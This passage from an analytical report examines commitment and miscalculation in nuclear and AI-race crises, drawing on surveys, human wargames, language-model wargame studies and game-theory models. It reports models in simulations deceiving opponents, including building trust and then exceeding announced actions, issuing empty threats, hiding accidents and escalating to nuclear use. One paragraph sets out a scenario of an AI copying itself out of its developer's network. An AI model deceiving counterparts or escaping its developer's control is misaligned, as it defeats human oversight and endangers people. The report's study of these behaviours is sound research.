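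Neither explanation involves correcting a false belief about Russia's resolve. If the uncertainty explanation is right, automation influenced the MPs by making them less sure what would happen. The case for commitment as a remedy for miscalculation assumes instead that a rival backs down because it now knows what to expect. The evidence is also thin, since 9% of 117 is about ten MPs, and each of them could see which two threats the researchers were comparing.

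The citizens' answers about accidents are at least as important as their answers about resolve. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and raised the perceived chance of accidental use by over 13 points if NATO stayed behind it. On these averages, holding back reduced the perceived danger no more under automation than under Putin's control. Fear of an accident might still make a government back down, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, but it might also lead the government to try to disable the machine, an option the survey did not offer.

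The description of the trigger may have contributed to both effects. The threat referred to the use of missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but the automated system would react to a NATO missile launch or the "deployment of strike aircraft", which could include aircraft that never attacked anyone. Respondents may have rated the automated system as more dangerous partly because more actions could trigger it.

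In both versions, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of automation, but it ruled out any mistake about whether the commitment existed. A real government would have to find out for itself, and Putin would have good reason to say that the system was on even if it wasn't. If respondents had put the chance that it was on at 40% and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12.3-point effect would have fallen to about 5 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could make the claim more believable by demonstrating the system, though a demonstration would not show whether it was on during a later crisis.

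In the first study, automation did not significantly change how threatening citizens found Russia, or their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to provoke a backlash. They note that any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed respondents so much that their alarm could hardly rise further, so the result doesn't rule out long-term drawbacks to automation.

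The invader makes the threat in this scenario, and the automated version makes some respondents less willing to defend an ally. A device that makes resolve more believable can therefore help whichever side uses it. Schwartz and Horowitz warn against building such systems, but say that states should prepare for adversaries who may be tempted to build them. A survey can't show how the same people would behave as a crisis unfolded. Simulated crises come closer to showing this.

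### Looking at a crisis from the other side

These experiments mostly concern whether a rival will carry out a threat. A false belief about the rival's intentions needs a different remedy. One common suggestion is perspective-taking, or imagining how a situation looks to the other side. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, many scholars believe perspective-taking would ease the security dilemma, and the idea has influenced the foreign policy of recent Democratic administrations in the United States.

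Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested perspective-taking on Chinese and American respondents in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They found that its effect depended on what people already believed, so it did not reliably calm them. This makes sense if people use their existing beliefs to imagine the other side's view. An American who thinks China wants to drive the United States out of Asia may try to see a naval exercise through Beijing's eyes and imagine a planner with that goal.

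Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a monograph on competition with China. She considers perspective-taking necessary but thinks it can make a conflict worse. She warns that American observers tend to assume that others think as they do, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial.

A government might try to correct the mistake by making a concession. In a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public, *Quick on the Draw* found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. The study attributes this to a bias towards negative information. Some of the scepticism may be reasonable, because the army could return. The experiment does not show whether a concession that is harder to reverse, such as destroying weapons, would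 have been more convincing.

Public opinion can also make it harder for a leader to step back after discovering a mistake. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page describes an experiment that Quek and his colleagues ran during the trade war between China and the United States. They found that some ways of presenting a retreat as a win reduced the political damage the Chinese government suffered from de-escalating. But the same language from the United States could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. How tightly a public pledge binds a leader therefore depends partly on how his rival describes the outcome, which he can't know when he makes the pledge.

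## Wargames with people and with language models

In a wargame, players make many moves, may misread each other's signals and face the consequences of their earlier commitments. The survey experiment on automated nuclear threats stopped when NATO had to decide whether to cross Putin's line. A wargame can continue and show what happens if somebody crosses it.

### Autonomous weapons as a signal

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore how artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons might affect non-nuclear crises. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players signalled resolve by changing how autonomously their systems operated. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

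These two results probably have the same cause. A commander who has no time to stop a machine can't easily back down or correct a mistake.

The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits Schelling's view that the Berlin garrison was valuable because its soldiers could die. But RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, so it is unclear how much the crews matter.

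One game can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. If autonomous weapons caused unintended escalation in one crisis in ten, a single game would have a 10% chance of showing it. Measuring the danger would take many games of the same crisis, some with autonomous weapons and some without. Running that many games with experts is expensive, but language models, the programs behind chatbots, can play hundreds cheaply.

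### The first crises with language models

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, to make military and diplomatic decisions for invented countries. Their options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and a language model also generated the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5.

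Lamparth and colleagues made a more useful comparison in 2024, between language models and national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models also failed to distinguish properly between kinds of opponent. A player with this weakness will often misjudge resolve, because it expects a cautious rival and a reckless one to respond in much the same way.

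### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's simulation recorded each player's statements separately from its actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced its own action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options came from a 30-step ladder adapted from Kahn, from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave the steps values from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the steps.

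| | Action matched signal | Action went further than signal | Average forecast error | Forecast at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 85 points | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 97 points | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 149 points | 8% |

These match rates are hard to interpret, because Payne counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal, and the steps are unevenly spaced. Limited economic sanctions are worth 20 points, while artillery exchanges and limited air strikes are worth 60. A model that signalled the sanctions and then launched the air strikes would therefore be scored as a match. Most adjacent nuclear steps are more than 50 points apart, so a one-step difference there usually counts as a mismatch.

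Claude's actions in Payne's games matched its signals 84% of the time below 200 points, but only 27% of the time between 200 and 500, where it usually went further than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Some of the drop could come from the spacing. Payne also appears to have grouped the turns by the action Claude took rather than the one it had announced, which makes actions in the higher group more likely to exceed their signals.

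### Threats that came too late or bound nobody

In describing his game's procedure, Payne writes that each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted, although another passage treats signals as communication within the turn. If the first account is right, a signal could not give the opponent a last clear chance to avoid a collision and could affect only the sender's reputation on later turns.

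The models also made 285 conditional threats. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them, and Payne concludes that the threats failed more often than they succeeded. But he counted a threat as a failure if the opponent stayed at the same level of escalation. A threat meant to prevent further escalation succeeds in that case, so the success rate may be higher than he suggests.

The rules did not require models to carry out their threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 threats and often did not follow through, so its opponents learned to discount what it said. They also learned to expect restraint. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models when there was no deadline, usually after responding mildly to escalation, but won six out of eight when there was one.

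In one of these, GPT-5.2's threats mostly went further than its actions for 18 turns. On the next turn, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional attack, citing this record of empty threats. Gemini mistakenly treated GPT-5.2's past restraint as a limit on what GPT-5.2 could do next. A binding promise not to use nuclear weapons would have made that forecast reliable, but GPT-5.2 had made none and was free to change course as the deadline approached.

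Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. His evidence is Claude's game against itself, which reached the nuclear level on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Both sides were also highly credible when GPT-5.2 played itself, but that game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini's game against itself reached the nuclear level on the first turn, although both sides had little credibility. Three games with three different models cannot show whether credibility makes war more or less likely.

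### Accidents that looked deliberate

Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a nuclear signal, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the model whose action had changed was told that this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that models consider telling the opponent, but no model told its opponent, and opponents generally interpreted the accidents as deliberate.

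Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and not their circumstances. But it was often reasonable to guess that the rival had escalated on purpose. Suppose a rival has an accident on 10% of its nuclear-level turns and deliberately exceeds its signal on 60% of the rest, close to Claude's rate at the highest levels. When this rival exceeds its signal, the cause is an accident only about one time in six. Admitting to an accident might not have helped, since a model that had escalated on purpose could have claimed one too.

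Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that followed extreme choices by GPT-5.2, including the tactical strikes against Gemini. These accidents illustrate how a player can lose control of a risk it has deliberately raised, but they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in reality, because Payne set the accident rate himself.

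### What the rules reward

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. Their most conciliatory action was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of their choices. After a nuclear-level action, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. For actions at or above the level of nuclear use, Payne gives that rate as 18% in his main text and 14% in an appendix.

The scoring probably explains much of this. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher step, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that attacked the other's capital alone could win.

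The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, they told the models that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate." They also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. That description weakens Payne's evidence that Gemini arrived on its own at Schelling's idea that looking irrational can be an advantage. The models have also learned from large amounts of text, including Cold War writing on strategy, so a model that reasons like Schelling does not independently confirm his theory.

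Payne answers that the models behaved differently from one another under the same prompts, and that each kept its own style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the prompts did not fully determine behavior, but it does not show that the models would have been as aggressive under rules that rewarded compromise.

Jensen and colleagues used a different design and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, asked each question five times and offered a fixed list of answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8–22%.

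GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In all eight of Payne's games with a deadline, it chose an action at or above the value of nuclear use. If it had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 11 turns, about the average length of those games, it would have used them in only about 20% of games. The comparison is imperfect because Payne's category includes some threats, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rules, the deadlines and the earlier moves had a strong effect.

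The models in Jensen and colleagues' study were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so another 21 games like Payne's might turn out quite differently. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. In a smaller check of the models' explanations, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

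In the same check, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers and propose something else. The models did this in 14 of 24 responses on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original list offered only cooperation or refusal. A simulation can therefore make agreement look less likely by leaving out the kind of commitment a player would prefer.

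Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) offers a partial comparison between eight models' actions in a simulated crisis over Greenland and human behaviour in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Even if the two matched closely, a model's play would not be a forecast of what a government will do, because a government has voters, generals and allies, and its leaders may die if they miscalculate. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so language models are more likely to influence a crisis by giving advice than by making those decisions.

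### Messages before an attack

Simpler games make it easier to isolate the effect of a promise. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On each turn, the players attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, but both prefer peace to attacking each other. Two-player games ended in war 65% of the time when the players could not communicate, and 42.5% of the time when they could send non-binding public messages.

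Chupilkin attributes the improvement to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes this doubtful. Players saw each other's messages only on the following turn, and his averages imply that all but about one of the 34 wars in the games with messages began on the first turn. The messages can hardly have prevented attacks on that turn, when no player had read any. The prospect of exchanging messages may have made the models less likely to attack immediately.

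*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose, in which both players see each other's messages before either acts. Its games include a stag hunt and a version of chicken. These messages are not binding either.

Models keep such promises far more often in some games, and in some rounds, than in others. *When Agents Lie* (2026) records how often GPT, Claude and Llama models broke commitments they had stated in repeated games. Llama players broke 98% of their commitments in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but 10% in one about a shared resource. In a game about contributing to a common fund, GPT players broke 97% in the first round and 5% in the tenth. A rival that used a model's record in one game to predict whether it would keep its commitments in another could make a serious mistake.

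### The missing experiment

A direct test of whether irreversible commitments reduce miscalculation would have to run the same crisis both with commitments that players can revoke and with commitments that they can't. None of the wargames and simulations described here makes that comparison, and no published study with language models appears to make it either.

Some work comes close to testing irreversible commitments in a crisis. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a chicken game and a separate task with a penalty for breaking a contract. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) studies abstract games in which players can bind themselves before they act. It notes that some conditional commitments require players to reveal their strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical. Rival governments would also find it difficult to reveal their strategies.

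Researchers could adapt Payne's simulation fairly easily. Each model would begin by choosing a threat. In half the games it could later ignore the threat, and in the other half the program would carry it out automatically. The opponent would sometimes learn of the threat at once and sometimes only after its next move, to test Kahn's condition that the other driver must be watching. Keeping the simulation's accidents, which average more than two per game, would show how often an automatic threat was triggered by something nobody had chosen.

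The scoring would need to penalize a small concession less than a nuclear war. The experiment would also need many more games. If war broke out in 40% of games with revocable threats, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%.

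## Analyses of the AI race: irreversible investment and preventive attack

Players in a nuclear wargame know roughly what the weapons can do. In the race to build advanced AI, the AI each side fears most does not exist yet and may never exist, so governments have to guess what the winner could do when they decide how much to invest and how much investment by a rival to tolerate.

### What the winner might gain

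Some analysts expect the winner of the AI race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026) explain the reasoning in *Demonstrating Restraint*, though they doubt the conclusion. A country with slightly better AI might use it to build still better AI, so a small lead could become a large one. The country might then design new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks or disable a rival's nuclear forces.

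Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks) would be decisive only under two conditions. It would have to arrive as a sudden leap, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, and it would have to stop a nuclear power from threatening to retaliate.

In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that the second condition is very unlikely to hold. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost at once, following a plan that nobody could test. If the plan had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of working, it would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could make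 the strike harder still by adding decoys.

A perfect missile shield wouldn't solve the problem either, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. Great wealth also wouldn't solve it. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

His argument is persuasive as long as the threatened state has time to adapt. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken nuclear forces as countries deploy them today, and that the effort to restore them might be dangerous. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether AI would improve faster than a rival could hide its missiles. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone had superintelligence. A reader who had studied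 the question replied that the chance was below 10%.

Who is right may not matter much for the risk of war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, points out that governments act on what they believe about AI. A state that wrongly expected its rival to become invincible could attack to prevent that.

### Moves that are hard to take back

A rival has to form its beliefs from what it can see. Moves in the AI race differ in how easily a state can undo them and in how much a rival can learn from them.

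| Move | How hard to undo | What a rival can see | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring an aim to win | Easy, at some cost in reputation | The words, but not what will follow | Intentions |
| Building data centres | Costly to abandon, easy to put to a new use | Size and location, but not purpose | Resolve and intentions |
| Building AI into the armed forces | Harder as plans come to depend on it | Very little | Whether a commitment exists and what triggers it |
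| Releasing a model's weights | Impossible once others have copies | The model, but not what its developer kept back | Intentions, and who carried out an attack |
| Deploying a system that nobody can recall | Impossible | What the system does, but perhaps not who ordered it | Whether the triggering event has happened |

Declarations are the easiest of these moves to make, but they can still alarm a rival. In 2024, as Katzke and Futerman recount, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The same year Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Neither the commission nor Amodei could commit the US government, but a foreign planner might not distinguish their statements from government policy. Patell and Guest cite research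 showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from a Google company, as a sign of American state power.

Data centres may reveal little about what a country intends, even though they cost far more than statements. Companies build them to make money, and a peaceful country would want them as much as an aggressive one. A rival that mistook commercial construction for a national effort would overestimate the government's resolve to win. Delaney notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can't easily tell what algorithms it runs. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, adds that one country may operate a data centre in another, which hides who controls it.

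A data centre's purpose is also much easier to change than its building. A cluster that designs medicines this year could design weapons the next, so even an accurate report of its present use would offer little lasting reassurance. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

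Military integration is harder to see and becomes harder to reverse as it proceeds. Fearon observes that turning an idea for drone swarms into a working force takes thousands of decisions about factories, procedures and training, and that reversing course would take thousands more. A rival may not know which responses the army has automated, and a response it doesn't know about can't deter it, just as throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken doesn't work if the other driver doesn't see it. Brundage warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before any leader can intervene.

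A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. A developer that publishes them can't get them back. In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that open weights let outsiders check a model and help states signal what they are doing. A rival can run the model to learn what it can do, and the developer gives up any lead that depended on keeping the model secret. But the developer may have a better model that it hasn't released, so a rival could be reassured too easily. Publication also gives the model to people whom no government controls. If one of them used it for a cyberattack, the victim might blame the country that built it.

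A stolen model also cannot be recalled, but its theft gives no evidence that the developer meant well. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

The last move in the table might not be deliberate. Brundage describes how an AI system could copy itself out of its developer's network to pursue its goals with less interference. If the system then broke into a foreign military network, the victim might think the developer's government had ordered an attack. The victim might not believe that government's claim to have lost control of the system, and even if it did, both sides might be unable to stop the system.

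### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who accept the usual reasons for an AI race should not want one. They assume, without defending either claim, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival.

If superintelligence would be decisive, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its owner might lose control of a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies. The sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage would also leave little time to make the system safe. If the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow their own government, so a country that raced to defend democracy might lose its own.

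Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma (their name for a stag hunt), in which each side wants to match the other's choice. Their illustrative payoffs are as follows, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The table in their paper appears to have the 0 and the 2 the wrong way round. As printed, it would make holding back better whatever the other side did, which contradicts their text.)

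If A thinks B will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* to A and racing is worth 1 + *t*. A should therefore hold back if *t* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This supports the paper's claim that inspectors would not need to be perfect, because a small amount of trust would be enough.

The threshold is so low because the payoffs make mutual restraint five times as good as winning. If racing alone were instead worth 9 and a race between both were worth 5, A would have to be more than 83% sure that B will hold back before holding back itself. If racing alone is worth 11, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

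An example from Katzke and Futerman also shows how demanding the condition can be. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore builds. To prefer restraint, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would hold back. But the example includes only the danger of losing control. If racing also added a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 25%, and the United States would do better to hold back. Their conclusion therefore holds only if the other dangers are large and governments recognise them.

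*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. Both tend to speed up if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, likewise argues that a halt can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions, but treats it as a separate question whether those conditions hold today.

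Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks. In practice, one government might put the chance of losing control of AI at 30% while another puts it at 1%. The second might race regardless of what the first did. Knowing this, the first might race too, even though it would have preferred restraint. A disagreement about technical risk can therefore start a race even when neither government has misjudged the other.

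### Racing despite the danger

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous shared danger would not restrain the two sides once a race was under way. In the model, the first side to deploy AGI takes almost the whole prize if the system is safe, but both sides suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

Suppose, using figures that are not Tan's, that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 300 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth −110 on average (50 − 150 − 10). Letting the rival deploy first is worth −150, because the follower gets none of the prize and runs the same risk. Each side therefore prefers to deploy first, even though it expects a net loss. If each side would lose 600 in a catastrophe, the figures become −260 and −300, so deploying first is still better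 by 40.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a side will deploy to get ahead of its rival if the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 320. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 600, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 620. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deployment less worthwhile without making either side less willing to deploy. In a policy version of this argument published by the Lowy Institute, Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

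The harm from a catastrophe drops out of the comparison only because the model assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if one side waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that if neither side deploys, nothing is gained or lost. Waiting is then worth −150*q*, which is better than deploying whenever *q* is below about 73%. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 600, the threshold rises to 87%. Greater danger therefore encourages restraint, unless each side is nearly sure that the other will deploy.

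This also explains much of Tan's disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, whose model he discusses. He argues that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies once each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Katzke and Futerman's model has an equilibrium in which both sides race, and Tan's describes how they would behave there. Whether governments are already in that position depends on what they believe, which we cannot determine from either model.

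Tan's result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. In the example, if the follower kept more than 40% of the prize, each side would rather let the other go first. Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, under which a state that waits survives. But if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, the two situations are more alike than Tan supposes.

His most troubling result concerns governments that trust themselves more than their rivals. Suppose each side thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and the other's only 40%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 300, each expects to gain 60 by deploying first, on top of any share of the prize. The more a government fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to deploy first. At least one government must be wrong about whose system is safer, yet both could rush to deploy in order to prevent a disaster,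 and their haste would make one more likely.

### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects to lose the race can also attack the leader's project. Delaney uses Fearon's two main explanations for war to show why it might. Rivals may disagree about how far ahead the leader is, because each keeps its best algorithms secret. More importantly, the leader can't make a believable promise about what it will do after it wins. Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, but not, by definition, one with a decisive advantage.

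In an illustrative case, B thinks A has an 80% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 50% chance of using it to end B's independence, which B counts as a loss of 100. If B does nothing, it expects to lose 40. A limited attack would halve A's chance of gaining the advantage, but B would lose 15 on average from the attack itself, counting the risk of a wider war. B would then expect to lose 35 in total, so it attacks. If the same promises of restraint lowered the 50% to 30%, B would expect to lose 24 by waiting and 27 by attacking, so it would not attack.

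Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe. B fears "trampling", their term for A destroying it as an independent state. A penalty that looks large today might be trivial beside what A could gain later, so an aggressive government could promise restraint and then break its word once it had the advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. A sincere government may also change its mind once it has the power, or be replaced by a less restrained one.

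But Patell and Guest don't think the problem is hopeless. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one for conquest. The rival may also expect to catch up later. Each of these beliefs reduces the reassurance it needs. In the example, if B thought A's chance of gaining the advantage was 50% instead of 80%, it would expect to lose 25 by waiting and 27.5 by attacking, so it would wait even without a promise.

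If Fearon is right, the true chance might be nearer 5%. B's expected loss from waiting would then be only 2.5, and a government that attacked because it believed the 80% figure would have started a war by miscalculation. It would have been wrong about the triggering event, because the advantage it feared was not really approaching. If the 80% figure was accurate and A really might use the advantage, a commitment problem would cause the same attack, and better information would not prevent it.

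An irreversible commitment to win the race differs from throwing out the steering wheel in chicken. A driver who swerves loses only face, but a state that gives way in this race may expect to end up at the winner's mercy. Removing that state's doubts about the leader's resolve could therefore make it more willing to attack.

Katzke and Futerman think a rival might choose a cyberattack or a conventional strike, hoping the fighting would stay limited. They cite a wargame about an AI race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly went to war. They also argue that protecting its research from spies would help the leader stay ahead but give rivals more reason to attack.

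Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, is more doubtful. Fear alone doesn't start a war, because a government also has to decide that attacking is a good idea given the likely response. China's leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal or copy the results and use them more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Delaney's readers raised similar objections. One expected most governments to doubt that a decisive advantage was possible and to see a rival's superintelligence as nowhere near a reason for a pre-emptive strike.

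These objections make a large open attack look unlikely, but sabotage would take fewer resources. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects would need very little investment, and that the victim might not be able to tell who was responsible. A state might therefore sabotage a project even if it thought the project posed little danger.

### Fast progress that rivals can't measure

Predictions of when AGI will arrive vary widely in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Writing in 2025, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away. Their different definitions of AGI explain part of the gap, and also show how hard it would be for two governments to agree on whether someone had built it.

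Brundage's evidence of speed comes partly from how long companies test their models before release. He writes that by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks, while two years earlier they sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Some of the change reflects better procedures, but he also points to models released with faults that more testing could have caught. He says the competitive balance can shift within weeks or months, so a foreign intelligence agency that took six months to assess a rival's best model might be describing one that was already out of date.

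Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty is the main danger, because governments that can't see each other's progress will assume the worst. She would prefer a faster race in which each side could observe the other's test results and computing power. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, since it leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also relies on transparency, which competitors have good reason to avoid and which might not calm a rival. Delaney favours transparency on balance, but warns that a country could become more worried after learning how advanced its adversary's AI is.

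Uncertainty could support either patience or planning for the worst. Suppose B initially sees a 10% chance that A is close to a decisive advantage. It then gets a report of a breakthrough. Such a report would appear 80% of the time if A were close and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the chance rises to about 31%. If B still thinks A is 50% likely to abuse the advantage, then under the earlier loss estimates it expects to lose about 15 by waiting and 23 by attacking, so waiting is better. A government that treated the worst case as certain would attack, even though A would not be close to a decisive advantage in more than two-thirds of such cases.

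Waiting is also risky, because B may not get another chance to act if the leap is sudden. But as long as progress is gradual, B can reconsider a decision to wait, whereas it can never take back an attack. It can also prepare for the worst without attacking. Fearon recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy and isolating their control systems from outside networks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to put avoiding disaster and keeping its long-term options open ahead of winning the race.

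Some precautions could instead alarm a rival. Fearon suggests that a state worried about missile defences might hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory to preserve its ability to retaliate. But a rival that found one would probably take it for the start of an attack.

### Is it an arms race?

Some analysts doubt that countries are running this kind of race. Kreps and colleagues note that the contributors to their collection use no single definition of a race, and they cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that identifies five races between the United States and China. According to Katzke and Futerman, the dominant view in American politics in late 2024 was that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence.

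The difference matters because a race for a general lead has no point at which one side has won. If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, a country that adopts it well could do better than the one that invented it, and being second to develop it would not be disastrous. One of Delaney's readers expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that developed slowly, as they did for computers. A rival that expected this would have little reason to attack a data centre.

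Private companies also do most of the AI development, and they want customers as well as technical leadership. Patell and Guest acknowledge that companies currently seem to have a stronger motive than the government to build powerful AI, but argue that the government could buy what the companies build. It has already awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million. Foreign governments might also overestimate how closely the companies and the government are linked.

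The phrase "arms race" can influence the behaviour it describes, even though the sceptics have a good case that it describes much of today's AI industry badly. In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state that believes its rival is racing does best to race, even if the rival only wanted better commercial software. In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. A Chinese official who read that title would have to decide whether it meant selling more software or gaining the power to overrule China, and American data centres would look much the same either way.

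## Binding threats and binding limits proposed for AI competition

A government may want to decide in advance how to respond to a rival's data centres, even if it can't tell what they are for. Analysts have proposed commitments ranging from a threat to wreck a rival's AI project to a shared limit on training. These commitments differ in what a state would have to observe and in whether it could undo a mistake.

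| Commitment | What the state must observe | What triggers action | Can it undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a rival's AI project | How close the project is to superintelligence | AI systems doing AI research without people | Lost work, mostly; a missile strike, no |
| Retaliate against sabotage | Who was responsible | Damage to its own project | Rarely |
| Respond to an attack automatically | Incoming weapons or forces | A sensor reading or an algorithm's judgement | Only if a person can step in first |
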